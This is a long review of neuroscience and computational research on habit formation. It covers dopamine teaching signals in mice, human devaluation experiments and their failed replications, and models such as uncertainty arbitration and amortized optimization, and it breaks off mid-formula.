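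To test whether this signal teaches the mice anything, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose, on trials where the sound called for a turn to one side. Over the session, the mice became biased toward that side. They were no more likely to turn that way on the trials when the light came on, so the dopamine was changing later choices rather than directly causing movement. Triggering it when the mouse reached the side port had no effect, and mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received it. In a small sample of four mice, the animals were also more likely to repeat their choice on the next trial after a larger natural dopamine response.

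### What repetition cannot learn by itself

Greenstreet and colleagues used a computer model to show the weakness of learning by repetition alone. A simulated mouse that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task. It began by choosing left and right at random and learned to keep doing so. A simulated mouse that learned only from reward did master the task, and one with both systems learned faster still. This last mouse learned from reward which way to turn for each sound, and once it was turning the right way more often than not, repetition strengthened the correct choice.

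The real mice followed a similar course. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it began to alter choices consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right. Mice with damage to this region performed about as well as healthy mice until they reached 60 to 70% correct, according to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), and then fell behind.

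In the model, control passed from reward learning to repetition because the researchers had designed the links strengthened by reward to fade with time. They based this assumption on earlier work on the striatum, but their experiments did not test it directly. After the shift, a separate component still stored the expected reward for each sound, but the model no longer used it to choose a side.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that the brain has the kind of teaching signal Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's account requires, but it does not show that habits depend on that signal. The experiment did not include a devaluation test, so nobody knows whether these well-trained mice were acting from habit in the sense that Adams's rats were. When the paper came out, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reported that the team was still testing whether habits need action prediction errors.

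The tail of the striatum is also separate from the DLS, the focus of most research on habits in rodents. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that dopamine linked to movement may carry action prediction errors in the DLS too, but they found responses to reward when they recorded from the rear of the DLS, just in front of the tail. Dopamine in the tail also rises when a mouse faces a threat. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the movement and threat signals, but they have not yet shown this.

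In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw raises a further objection. Dopamine falls when an expected reward fails to arrive, and he says the case would be more conclusive if it also fell when an animal withheld an expected action. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the mouse research, replies that holding back often involves tensing muscles, which might itself count as an unexpected action.

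In the simple rule for H, doing something else weakens the old tendency. Greenstreet and colleagues never saw dopamine in the tail of the striatum fall at the time of an action, so they left negative errors out of the model they compared with their recordings. Without negative errors, an old tendency does not fade when the animal changes its behavior. The H of 0.98 in the worked example would still be 0.98 after ten trials of something else, and the brain would store the new habit alongside the old one. This has some support from monkeys, which keep links between objects and actions for more than 100 days without reward. These links depend on the tail of the caudate, which corresponds to the tail of the striatum in mice.

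A prediction error unrelated to value need not produce a habit, either. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues unrelated to food. Dopamine release in the DMS and in part of the lower striatum tracked the rats' prediction errors. A rat can learn from such errors that one cue follows another, and later use that knowledge to plan.

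### Two shapes worth five points

Value and repetition are hard to separate in ordinary behavior because people and animals mostly repeat actions that are rewarded. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues designed a task that separates the two (*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, 2024). Their study was a registered report, meaning they set out their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

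Participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, each worth a fixed number of points. Suppose a pentagon and a circle were both worth five. In training, the pentagon usually appeared beside a shape worth three, so a participant trying to earn points would usually choose it. The circle usually appeared beside a shape worth seven, so the participant would usually reject it. After every choice, the screen showed what both shapes were worth, so people could learn the circle's value without choosing it. Training lasted five days, with 160 choices a day and less than a second for each. The researchers then paired the pentagon with the circle for the first time.

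The 213 participants in the analysis tended to choose shapes they had chosen more often in training, and they chose them faster. The effect on choices was small, and the difference in points had about ten times as much influence on the same scale. Participants came to like the more valuable shapes better, but not the frequently chosen ones. If repetition had raised a stored value, ratings of the frequently chosen shapes should probably have risen too, so this result favors the explanation that people simply tend to repeat their choices.

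But the pentagon had also usually been the better of the two shapes on the screen, so someone who stored values relative to the alternatives would prefer it even with no tendency to repeat past choices. People still favored shapes worth more points overall, so Nebe and colleagues could rule out choices based only on relative value. Relative value may still have contributed.

Another of their tasks avoids this problem by removing rewards. Participants were told to choose whichever of two figures a frame marked, and for one pair it marked the same figure 80% of the time. When participants were later free to choose, they slightly favored the figure they had selected more often. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and neither response times nor liking showed the same pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that following an instruction may be rewarding in itself.

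The computer models gave mixed results. In the preregistered comparison, a model that learned only from reward explained choices in the points task better than one that combined reward with repetition, though the method had about a 25% chance of mistaking the combined model for the simpler one. In a version tested later, outside the registered plan, giving more weight to repetition meant giving less to reward. This version fit clearly best for 211 of the 213 people. The choices themselves are stronger evidence than the models, and they suggest that repetition makes people slightly more likely to choose an option again, apart from any effect of reward. Devaluation tests are needed to show whether this effect would keep people choosing an option after its outcome lost its value.

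### Repeating whole sequences

People can also develop a tendency to repeat a sequence of actions. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people move a character around a five-by-five grid. In each trial, they had six seconds to make four moves and tried to get a points total as close as possible to a target. The target and the points on the grid kept changing, so the same four moves could be excellent in one trial and mediocre in another.

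The model that best explained participants' choices combined how well each sequence of four moves was likely to score with how often the person had already used it. It counted uses of the whole sequence, regardless of how well it had scored, so the tendency to repeat was tied to the chunk. However, the researchers had encouraged repetition by highlighting one sequence throughout as a default, and they state that they were not testing whether habits form.

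Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, tested repetition against reward more directly. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press whichever of four keys matched a target on the screen. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which the researchers did not mention. Occasionally two targets appeared at once, and participants chose one. One target brought a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and either could be the next step in the sequence.

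The researchers measured the pull of the sequence from each person's history. If someone had pressed the first two keys of the sequence 50 times and followed them with the third key on 45 of those occasions, the third key scored 0.9. Models in which the pull grew with repetition explained choices better than models in which it stayed constant. The pull also depended on the situation, with people using the habit when it pointed to the better target and holding it back when it pointed to the worse one.

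This is good evidence for repetition, but only limited evidence for chunks. The score depends on the last two presses, so it measures a chain in which each short run of actions prompts the next. A true chunk would start as a unit and run to its end, but key presses alone may not show whether people formed one.

In the two models, a repetition from the first minute of the experiment also counts as much as one from a moment ago. Under the rule for H, the older repetition counts less, because each update shrinks the contribution of everything before it. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a color-sorting experiment in which how recently people had made a response predicted their behavior better than how often they had made it. This result favors a rule that gives older repetitions less weight, at least over short periods. But the researchers doubt that recency explains ordinary habits, because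 experiments on those habits usually keep recency constant while varying the amount of practice.

### Combining the accounts

The accounts are compatible if each describes a different part of the process. Rewards, through stored values or planning, would determine what an animal does at first. Repetition would then strengthen whatever it keeps doing, whether a single press or a whole sequence. Greenstreet and colleagues' mice fit this arrangement well, since repetition helped them only after they had learned from reward what was worth repeating.

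The stored-value and repetition accounts still predict opposite outcomes when a habit starts to bring something unpleasant. Adams's results do not distinguish between them, because the rats still had goal-directed control and could have used it to stop. A better test would be to train rats until they press from habit, silence the rear DMS, and then let them earn the food they now dislike. The rats should press less as the bad pellets add up if the habit is a stored value, but keep pressing if it is only a tendency to repeat.

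## Do people form habits through repetition as rats do?

A 2009 experiment seemed to show that people, like Adams's heavily trained rats, keep pressing for a reward they no longer want, but several larger attempts to repeat the result have failed. People do show effects of long practice when they have only a fraction of a second to respond, which suggests that they form habits but usually override them. These experiments involved a few days of practice at most, so they provide little evidence about habits that people build over years.

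### Pressing for chocolate and corn chips

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for 32 hungry people in a brain scanner. Pressing a button could earn M&M's when one abstract pattern was on the screen, and pressing a different button could earn corn chips when another pattern appeared. People pressed as often as they liked, and a new reward became available every ten seconds on average. Interval schedules of this kind produce habits quickly in rats.

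Half the people trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half trained six times as long over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test in which they received no snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on. The three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other snack, even though both groups' liking for it had fallen by a similar amount. The researchers excluded one unusual participant from the three-day group, but including that person did not change the conclusion.

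In the three-day group, a region at the rear of the right putamen responded more strongly to the patterns at the end of training than at the beginning. This region corresponds roughly to the rat's DLS, so the change fits the standard account of habits. The response grew during each day but had partly fallen by the start of the third day.

However, the link between this activity and habit is indirect. The test was too short to give usable brain data, so the scans show activity during training, not while people pressed for a snack they didn't want. A direct comparison of the two groups' scans also found no difference in the putamen.

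### Five failed attempts

Two research groups, one in Amsterdam and one in Cambridge, each tried and failed to produce habits in people through long training. After learning of each other's failures, they published them together in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). The last two of the paper's five experiments used Tricomi and colleagues' task.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Amounts of training compared |
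|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a mild electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Points | 43 | One or three days |
| Snacks (Tricomi's task) | 64 | 12 or 72 blocks per cue, over one or three days |
| Snacks (Tricomi's task) | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks per cue, over one or three days |

To make the shock or noise irrelevant, the experimenters unplugged an electrode or took out an earpiece while the participant watched. In the points experiment, they announced that certain coins would now subtract points. Extra training did not make people respond less to the change in any of the five experiments.

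In the last experiment, people in the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 in the one-day group. Both groups cut back on the snack they had filled up on. The experimenters then showed each pattern for only 0.8 seconds and asked people to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The amount of training again made no difference.

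Small differences in procedure might explain why the original result did not replicate. Tricomi and colleagues told people on the first day that they need not keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, while the three-day group heard it two days before. The timing of this instruction, rather than the number of presses, could have produced the difference between the groups. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day, which may have kept the three-day group attentive to what they wanted, though the researchers suspect the effect was minor. Their participants also worked outside a scanner, where noise and stress might encourage habits.

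Larger studies have made an overlooked detail of this kind less likely. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reported a joint replication by four laboratories with more than 300 people. Tricomi and both her original co-authors took part, and the laboratories registered their plan in advance. None of them found an effect of training duration. Another replication, *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (2022), trained 62 people for three days and 61 for one, and put them in a scanner. It found no effect of training duration either, so scanner noise is probably not the overlooked detail.

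### Why extra practice might not show

De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short or too concentrated. Participants who trained for three days pressed far more often than Adams's rats, but in only a few sittings. Adams's rats formed a habit from a given amount of pressing only when it was spread over more days.

Having more than one action may also have mattered. In the first three experiments, people had to pick the correct one of two responses, and rats trained with two actions to choose from tend to stay goal-directed even after long training. In the snack experiments, only one button was useful at a time, but the useful button changed about every half-minute. By contrast, each rat in the classic experiments repeats one action for one reward.

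Alternatively, people may form the habit but notice that the situation has changed and stop themselves. The experimenters made this easy by drawing attention to the change and usually letting people press at their own pace. A participant could think "I don't want any more M&M's" and leave the button alone, however strong the urge to press.

Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder gives this idea some support. In an earlier version of the shock experiment, patients did as well as healthy people after brief training, but after more training they pressed more often than healthy people to avoid a shock that could no longer come. De Wit and colleagues suggest that training may have strengthened the response in both groups, and that only the patients failed to hold it back. The devaluation test alone cannot distinguish weak goal-directed control from a strong habit, either in these patients or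 in rats without a working DMS.

### Did people still want the snack?

Pool and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that sorted people by how much their pressing had changed after devaluation. Most people in both groups had barely changed it. They proposed that the task might produce habits within one day, so that two more days of training had no further effect. In another unplanned analysis, people with little anxiety and worry seemed to start out goal-directed and become habitual with training, while more stressed people seemed habitual from the start.

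In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the opposite explanation, that many of these people kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. Someone full of M&M's at noon may want more in the evening. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or kept pressing because they were bored or thought the experimenters wanted them to. These are all reasons to press for a result, so the behavior would be goal-directed even though the test would count it as a habit.

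To make the loss of value harder to ignore, they replaced the snacks with money. In their version, 107 students collected pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added to their pay. After training, the students read that, because of a crisis, collecting one of the two would now reduce their pay. Again, those who had trained for three days were no more habitual than those who had trained for one.

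Pool and colleagues' sorting method put 71 of the 107 people in the group that adjusted strongly. That group included 40 of the 52 people with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training. Most of the other 36 also adjusted somewhat, and a few were misclassified because they had pressed so rarely in training that even stopping completely looked like a small change. If the task quickly produced habits in nearly everyone, far fewer people should have adjusted.

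Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that people who still rated the devalued reward relatively highly changed their pressing less. The correlation was 0.32 in their own data, and 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalyzed the two large snack replications. Even 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but these ratings cannot show that it explains most of them. The researchers also did not test a comparison group with snacks, so money may have changed people's behavior for other reasons, such as greater motivation. Weak devaluation also does not easily explain Tricomi and colleagues' 2009 result, because both of their groups had lost their liking for the snack about equally.

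*Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that illustrates the same worry. Experimenters made lemonade taste bad, then measured whether a cue for lemonade still made people work for it. The cue lost its effect if people had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not if they could put off drinking it.

Eder and colleagues then ran a preregistered brain-scanning experiment with 41 people. Participants first learned which shapes went with which of three invented currencies, and separately learned which buttons earned each currency. In the test that followed, seeing a shape made people press the button for the matching currency more often. After the experimenters announced that one currency was worthless, its shape no longer had this effect, but the shapes for the other two still did. Some researchers had treated the effect as a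 sign of habit because in earlier studies it often persisted after a reward lost its value.

If people had been holding back an urge to press, activity should have risen in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in deciding when to apply mental effort. Instead, activity fell both there and in the putamen, relative to when people saw a shape that earned nothing. Much of this difference came from a stronger response to the unrewarded shape, which the researchers struggled to explain. The putamen change was well forward of the region that Tricomi and colleagues had identified. The experiment shows that people can take a reward's current value into account even when a cue prompts the action, but it cannot show what long practice would have done, because the participants had never practiced pressing a button in response to a shape.

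### Half a second to respond

If people form habits but override them, the habits should be easier to see when people have too little time to override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that tested this. People learned which of four responses went with each of four symbols, and practiced for one session or four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the symbols.

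When people had to respond very soon after a symbol appeared, those with four days of practice gave the old response more often than those with one session. When they had longer to prepare, the amount of practice made no difference. This suggests that the symbol quickly brought the old response to mind, and that people could replace it if they had a moment. However, the experiment changed which response was correct rather than making a reward unwanted, so it tests how well a practiced response survives new instructions, not how well it survives a loss of value.

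Luque and colleagues combined time pressure with devaluation. They measured the switch cost, which is how much longer people take to respond correctly when they have to replace a practiced response. Suppose someone has learned to press left when a blue cookie appears, because left earns gold. Gold then becomes worthless, so the person should press right for a small prize instead. If the blue cookie still triggers the old response, the person has to stop it before pressing right, so the habit can slow them down even if they never make a mistake. Switch costs grew with training, but only when people had to respond quickly.

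De Wit and colleagues' speeded snack test had shown no such effect, possibly in part because people in that test only had to refrain from pressing, whereas in these later experiments they had to choose a different response. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite evidence from Du and Haith that practice makes choosing a response habitual more readily than starting it. Tests in which people only have to withhold a response may therefore miss much of what practice has changed.

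### Cookies for aliens

In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) studied switch costs in the brain. They recruited 33 people for a scanning experiment and analyzed data from 28. Participants fed cookies of four colors to two aliens, one on each side of the screen. Giving a cookie to the correct alien earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, while giving it to the wrong one earned a coin worth five. Participants had 600 milliseconds to answer. Over three days, two of the colors appeared 3.5 times as often as the other two.

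On the third day, the experimenters announced that either gold or diamonds were now worthless, so people had to give the affected cookies to the other alien to earn the coin. The switch cost was larger for the heavily trained cookies, and accuracy for these cookies also fell more from its training level.

This comparison has a weakness, because people had also become faster with the heavily trained cookies. Suppose someone responds to a heavily trained cookie in 350 milliseconds and to a less trained one in 400, then takes 450 for both after devaluation. The switch cost is 100 milliseconds for the first cookie and 50 for the second, even though the person now responds to both equally fast. The larger switch cost could mean that the old response interferes with the new one, or only that the speed gained through practice does not carry over to a new response.

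Michiels and colleagues argue that losing the benefit of practice is enough to show a habit. They acknowledge that animal researchers set a stricter standard, under which heavily trained animals must do worse after the change than less trained animals. By that standard, a larger switch cost alone is weaker evidence of a habit than an increase in old responses, like the one in Hardwick's experiment.

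The scans fit the usual division of the striatum, with some qualifications. During training, the rear of the putamen was more active for heavily trained cookies, but this difference appeared only when the researchers searched the striatum alone, not when they searched the whole brain. The caudate, which corresponds roughly to the rat's DMS, was more active for the less trained cookies. After devaluation, the researchers found more striatal activity for the heavily trained cookies in neither search.

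People with more activity in the left rear putamen during training tended to have larger switch costs later (a correlation of 0.48). But the researchers checked more than 25 brain regions, and no correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for that many comparisons. The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, when they used plain response times after devaluation instead of switch costs.

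In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 26 people and analyzed data from 25. They used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the left premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements and is connected to the putamen. Accuracy improved for all the cookies, both during training and after devaluation, and response times did not change. If the pulses had weakened habits specifically, accuracy should have improved mainly when people had to abandon a heavily trained response. The pulses might have reduced people's reliance on habit throughout, but they might equally have improved attention or motivation.

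### Predicting who will ignore the change

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain activity during learning could predict who would later ignore a devaluation, whereas studies of training length test whether practice changes the average person. Their preprint covers 199 people, 144 of them healthy and 55 with various psychiatric diagnoses. In the scanner, participants swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold and silver coins. The experimenters then announced that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, and gave participants 90 seconds to swipe without seeing what they had earned.

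Some people swiped almost entirely for the coin that still had value, while others split their swipes about evenly. Among the first 108 healthy people, a statistical cutoff classed 55 as goal-directed and 53 as habitual. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the two groups by their patterns of brain activity during learning, after removing differences in how fast people swiped. It succeeded only with activity in the left rear putamen, where it classified about 63% of people correctly.

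The researchers then tested the program on people it had not trained on. They measured its performance by AUC, which is the chance that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen habitual person and a randomly chosen goal-directed one. Guessing would give 0.5. The program scored 0.67 for 36 healthy people and 0.74 for the 55 patients. Testing on new people makes it much less likely that the program had picked up on chance patterns in the first group, but it is still far too inaccurate to predict with any confidence what a particular person will do.

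It is less clear that the people in the habitual group had formed habits. They had trained for at most twenty minutes, on a ratio schedule, which tends to keep rats goal-directed. Johri and colleagues checked that devaluation had worked by letting people pick coins directly, and excluded those who did not clearly favor the coin that still had value. However, people who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed. Someone who did not know this could want only silver coins and still swipe both ways without having formed a habit.

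This confusion probably does not explain the whole result. The program still scored 0.63, somewhat better than chance, after the researchers adjusted for differences in task behavior, psychological measures and demographics. Activity in the putamen also increased over training, as in Tricomi and colleagues' study, but on the other side of the brain. Everyone received the same amount of training, so the experiment cannot show whether more repetition would have moved people from one group to the other. It also cannot show whether the activity reflects a lasting trait or how someone approached the task that day.

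### Months, years and old age

Everyday habits have far longer to develop than laboratory ones. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. That could explain why three days of pressing buttons often fails to produce one. But diary studies usually rely on how automatic a behavior feels, so the 66-day average doesn't measure how long someone must practice before failing a devaluation test.

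Other research on daily life comes closer to such a test. People's intentions predict their behavior poorly once they have done something many times, as one would expect if the situation triggers the behavior. In a field experiment, moviegoers who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than those with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so fondness for popcorn alone does not explain the difference. But the experimenters did not create the habit, so they could not show that repetition caused it. People who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from other people in other ways.

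People could come to rely more on habit over a lifetime because they accumulate well-practiced actions, or because they fall back on habit more readily, even in unfamiliar tasks. Diary studies are relevant to the first possibility and studies of aging to the second. De Wit and colleagues report that healthy older people respond less to devaluation than younger people do. Older people have had no more practice than younger ones at a new laboratory task, so decades of repetition cannot explain the difference. Older people may form habits faster, or they may be less able to keep track of what each action brings and adjust to a change.

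The monkeys kept links between objects and actions for more than 100 days without reward, which shows that the primate striatum can support very durable learning. A human habit could therefore plausibly survive for years without practice. But the monkeys' memories do not show that control keeps shifting toward habit as practice continues, because remembering an old response for months is different from relying on it more and more.

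The experiments that varied how much people practiced lasted four days at most, and even Adams's rats trained for days or weeks. Claims that people shift from goal-directed action to habit over decades therefore extend these results far beyond the periods tested. A direct test would follow the same people as they repeated an action for months or years, and check at intervals whether they could still change it quickly when its result lost its value.

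## When does it pay to store an answer instead of working it out?

A stored answer saves time and effort, but it can go out of date. Several theories treat habit as a sensible response to this trade-off, though they differ on when an animal should stop working out what to do and rely on a stored answer. They explain much of the evidence from rats, including some of the exceptions. They also explain how a rat following a sensible rule can end up pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

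### Trusting the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has two controllers that estimate the value of the same actions, one by planning and the other by looking up stored values. Each controller also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and for each action the brain uses the more certain one. Daw and colleagues linked planning to the prefrontal cortex, probably working with the DMS, and stored values to the DLS.

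Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's true value, which is different from the reward being random. After thousands of presses, a rat may have learned that half of them bring food. It is then certain of the value of pressing, even though it can't predict whether the next press will bring food.

Planning works better than using stored values early in learning because it gets more out of limited experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then put its nose in a food tray, and it has just found its first pellet there. If it has already noticed that pressing makes something drop into the tray, it can use planning to conclude at once that pressing is worthwhile. Stored values take longer to learn because the value of pressing depends on the stored value of the next step. The first pellet raises the value of checking the tray, and the value of pressing starts to rise only the next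 time the rat presses.

Stored values come to control behavior late in training because practice never removes all the errors from planning. Searching through many possible futures takes time and memory, so the brain has to simplify the search, for instance by ignoring some possibilities. Daw and colleagues represented the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds hardly any noise, so with enough training the stored value of pressing becomes more certain than the value computed by planning. In their simulations, devaluation then no longer reduced pressing.

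The theory assumes that the world may change and that old experience gradually becomes less relevant, so neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain. This helps explain why rats that can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another stay goal-directed even after long training. Their experience is spread over more actions, so the stored values are never based on enough recent evidence to replace planning.

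The theory also predicts that checking the tray stays goal-directed for longer than pressing, because checking is closer to the food and takes less planning. The evidence for this was thin in 2005, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was statistically significant only when healthy rats were pooled with two groups that had brain damage. Bar Or and Klavir's mice later showed a similar difference between pressing and checking the spout.

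### Thinking only when it is worth the time

In Daw and colleagues' model, the planner always runs, even when the brain doesn't use its answer, so practice saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that animals do speed up with practice. Rats learning a maze often pause at a fork and look both ways before they choose, and they do this much less after long training. Keramati and colleagues therefore proposed that an animal first judges whether planning is worth the time, and plans only if it is.

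Planning is useful only if it could change the animal's choice. Suppose one action is the favorite and an alternative looks worse by an amount d. Working out the true value of the alternative gains nothing if it really is worse, and if it turns out to be better, the gain is the difference between the two. The animal doesn't know the answer in advance, but it can average over the possibilities. If its estimate of the alternative follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is:

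gain = σφ(d/σ) − dΦ(−d/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The cost of planning is the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime:

cost = average reward per second × seconds spent thinking

Suppose the alternative looks 0.5 units worse than the favorite, thinking takes half a second, and the animal has been earning 0.05 units of reward per second. The animal then gives up 0.025 units of reward by thinking.

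| Standard deviation of the alternative's value | Expected gain from thinking | Cost | Does the animal think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.1 | Practically zero | 0.025 | No |

Early in training, the standard deviation of the animal's value estimate is large, so the animal thinks before it acts. As experience reduces the standard deviation, the gain from thinking falls below the reward lost during the delay, and the animal relies on stored values. It would switch sooner if rewards were more plentiful. At 0.1 units of reward per second, half a second of thought would lose 0.05 units, and the animal would not think even with a standard deviation of 0.5.

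The same formula explains why rats with two equally good options stay goal-directed. If d is zero, the expected gain is about 0.4σ, which is still 0.04 when the standard deviation σ is only 0.1. The animal keeps thinking because even a small error in its estimates could make it choose the worse option.

Keramati and colleagues simulated rats that could press a lever or go straight to the food tray, and devalued the food after either 40 or 240 training trials. The rats trained for 40 trials were still planning, and they immediately became no more likely to press the lever than to go to the tray. Those trained for 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and at first they pressed as before. Without food, however, their average reward gradually fell, so they gave up less by taking time to think. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made thinking more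 useful. Eventually these rats started planning again and changed their behavior. The theory therefore predicts that habitual animals will slow down partway through a devaluation test, when they start deliberating again.

The theory also fits some data on reaction times. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of two symbols, and the experimenters then reversed the rule without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were working out a rule than once they knew it, and the delay returned after the reversal. The duration of the movement itself did not change.

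People also take longer to choose when they have more options, and practice removes this effect. The simulations reproduced both results, but their thinking time rose linearly with the number of options, while people's rises more and more slowly.

The theory assumes that the planner has perfect information, which overstates the value of planning at the start of a new task, when neither controller has learned anything. An animal following the rule would then waste time deliberating when it would do better to try something. Keramati and colleagues accept this but argue that the phase is short because the planner learns quickly.

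### Why devaluation goes unnoticed

An animal that follows this rule uses its stored values to decide whether to think, even though thinking might correct those values. Suppose a well-trained rat has stored a value of 1 for pressing a lever and 0.5 for doing something else, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then eats the food away from the lever and becomes ill, so pressing is now worth −1. If the rat stopped to think, it would switch actions and be better off by 1.5. But because the illness happened away from the lever, it changed neither the stored values nor the rat's confidence in them, which depends on how reliable they have been. The rat therefore still calculates that thinking would gain it almost nothing.

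Daw and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness because it compares how certain the two estimates are, not how far apart they are. Even if the planner's estimate that the food is now disgusting were quite certain, the stored value would still control pressing if it were slightly more certain.

Both rules can be sensible on average and still fail in this way. If rewards seldom change while an animal is elsewhere, it loses little by trusting a stored value that has long been accurate. Experimenters using outcome devaluation deliberately create the rare case in which a stored value held with high confidence is wrong.

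Most participants in the human experiments avoided the problem when told about the change. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain this, because instructions can change the information the animal uses to plan but not whether it plans.

### Amortization

Computer scientists have a more general way of describing stored solutions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts with a problem that comes up again and again in slightly different forms. In each situation x, the task is to find the answer y with the lowest cost f:

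y\*(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x)

One way to choose an answer is to search for the best one every time, using a cost function to compare the possibilities. Amortization instead means training a model to predict the answer, ŷ(x), directly from the situation, x. The full definition specifies the cost function, the possible answers and situations, how often each situation comes up, the model, and a loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces.

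An engineer can choose between two main kinds of loss. The first is the average of ‖y\*(x) − ŷ(x)‖² over the situations, where y\*(x) is the best answer, worked out in advance, and ŷ(x) is the model's answer. Amos describes training this way as distilling known solutions into a faster model. The second uses the objective itself, and the model is adjusted until its own answers make the objective low, without anyone working out the best answers. Matching known answers is convenient when the objective is slow to calculate, but it treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, even if one is harmless and another is disastrous.

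The time saved can be very large. In one of Amos's examples, solving 1,024 problems from scratch took eight seconds, while a trained model produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

Amos calls a model fully amortized if it does not use the cost function after training. This precisely describes what goes wrong in a devaluation test. For a rat, x is the sight of the lever, y is what the rat does, and f depends on how much it wants the food. Illness changes f but not x, so a fully amortized rat gives the same response as before. A semi-amortized model still uses the cost function after training, typically to improve its answer over several steps. A rat that worked this way could adjust to the illness, but it would have to do some computation each time.

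Whether storing an answer is worthwhile depends on how often the problem comes up. Suppose that working out an answer takes 2 seconds, recalling it takes 0.1, and learning it takes half an hour of practice. Each use saves 1.9 seconds, so it takes about 950 uses to make up for the practice. If occasional mistakes are equivalent to losing 0.9 seconds per use on average, it takes 1,800. If the world changes and the stored answer is wrong more often, the benefits might never make up for the practice.

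Storing an answer also takes up memory. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, apply the idea to reasoning and suggest that a mind should favor storing results it needs often. Storing a complex result saves more computation but uses more memory, and it is hardly worth storing if the mind can quickly assemble it from simpler results it already has.

An animal could acquire its stored answers from the rewards it receives or from its own planning. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes how a planner can train stored values on the imagined results of actions. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, go further and treat habits as saved results of deliberation. Their example is a tourist who compares routes into a new city on the first visit and takes the same metro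 line from then on. The saved choice is safe to use as long as the routes and the tourist's preferences stay the same, but if a station closes, the tourist has to notice and plan again. Deliberation is probably not the only source of habits, though, because rats with a damaged rear DMS still develop lever pressing that looks habitual.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a recent proposal that combines the idea of saved deliberation with Keramati and colleagues' rule. In this proposal, the animal starts with a way of behaving stored in the frontal cortex and striatum, and gradually improves it by planning with the help of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It stops planning when further improvement is no longer worth the time.

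### A short description of behavior

Habits may have uses besides saving time. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, propose that habits are a way of describing one's own behavior briefly. Suppose someone drives to work every day except Tuesday, when they take the same road to the gym. "Drive to work" is a short description that covers most days, with Tuesday as an exception. A default that covered every case would be longer, and without any default, each trip would need its own description.

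In the theory, π stands for the probabilities with which the animal actually chooses each action, and π₀ stands for a simpler set of default probabilities. The animal tries to maximize:

average reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

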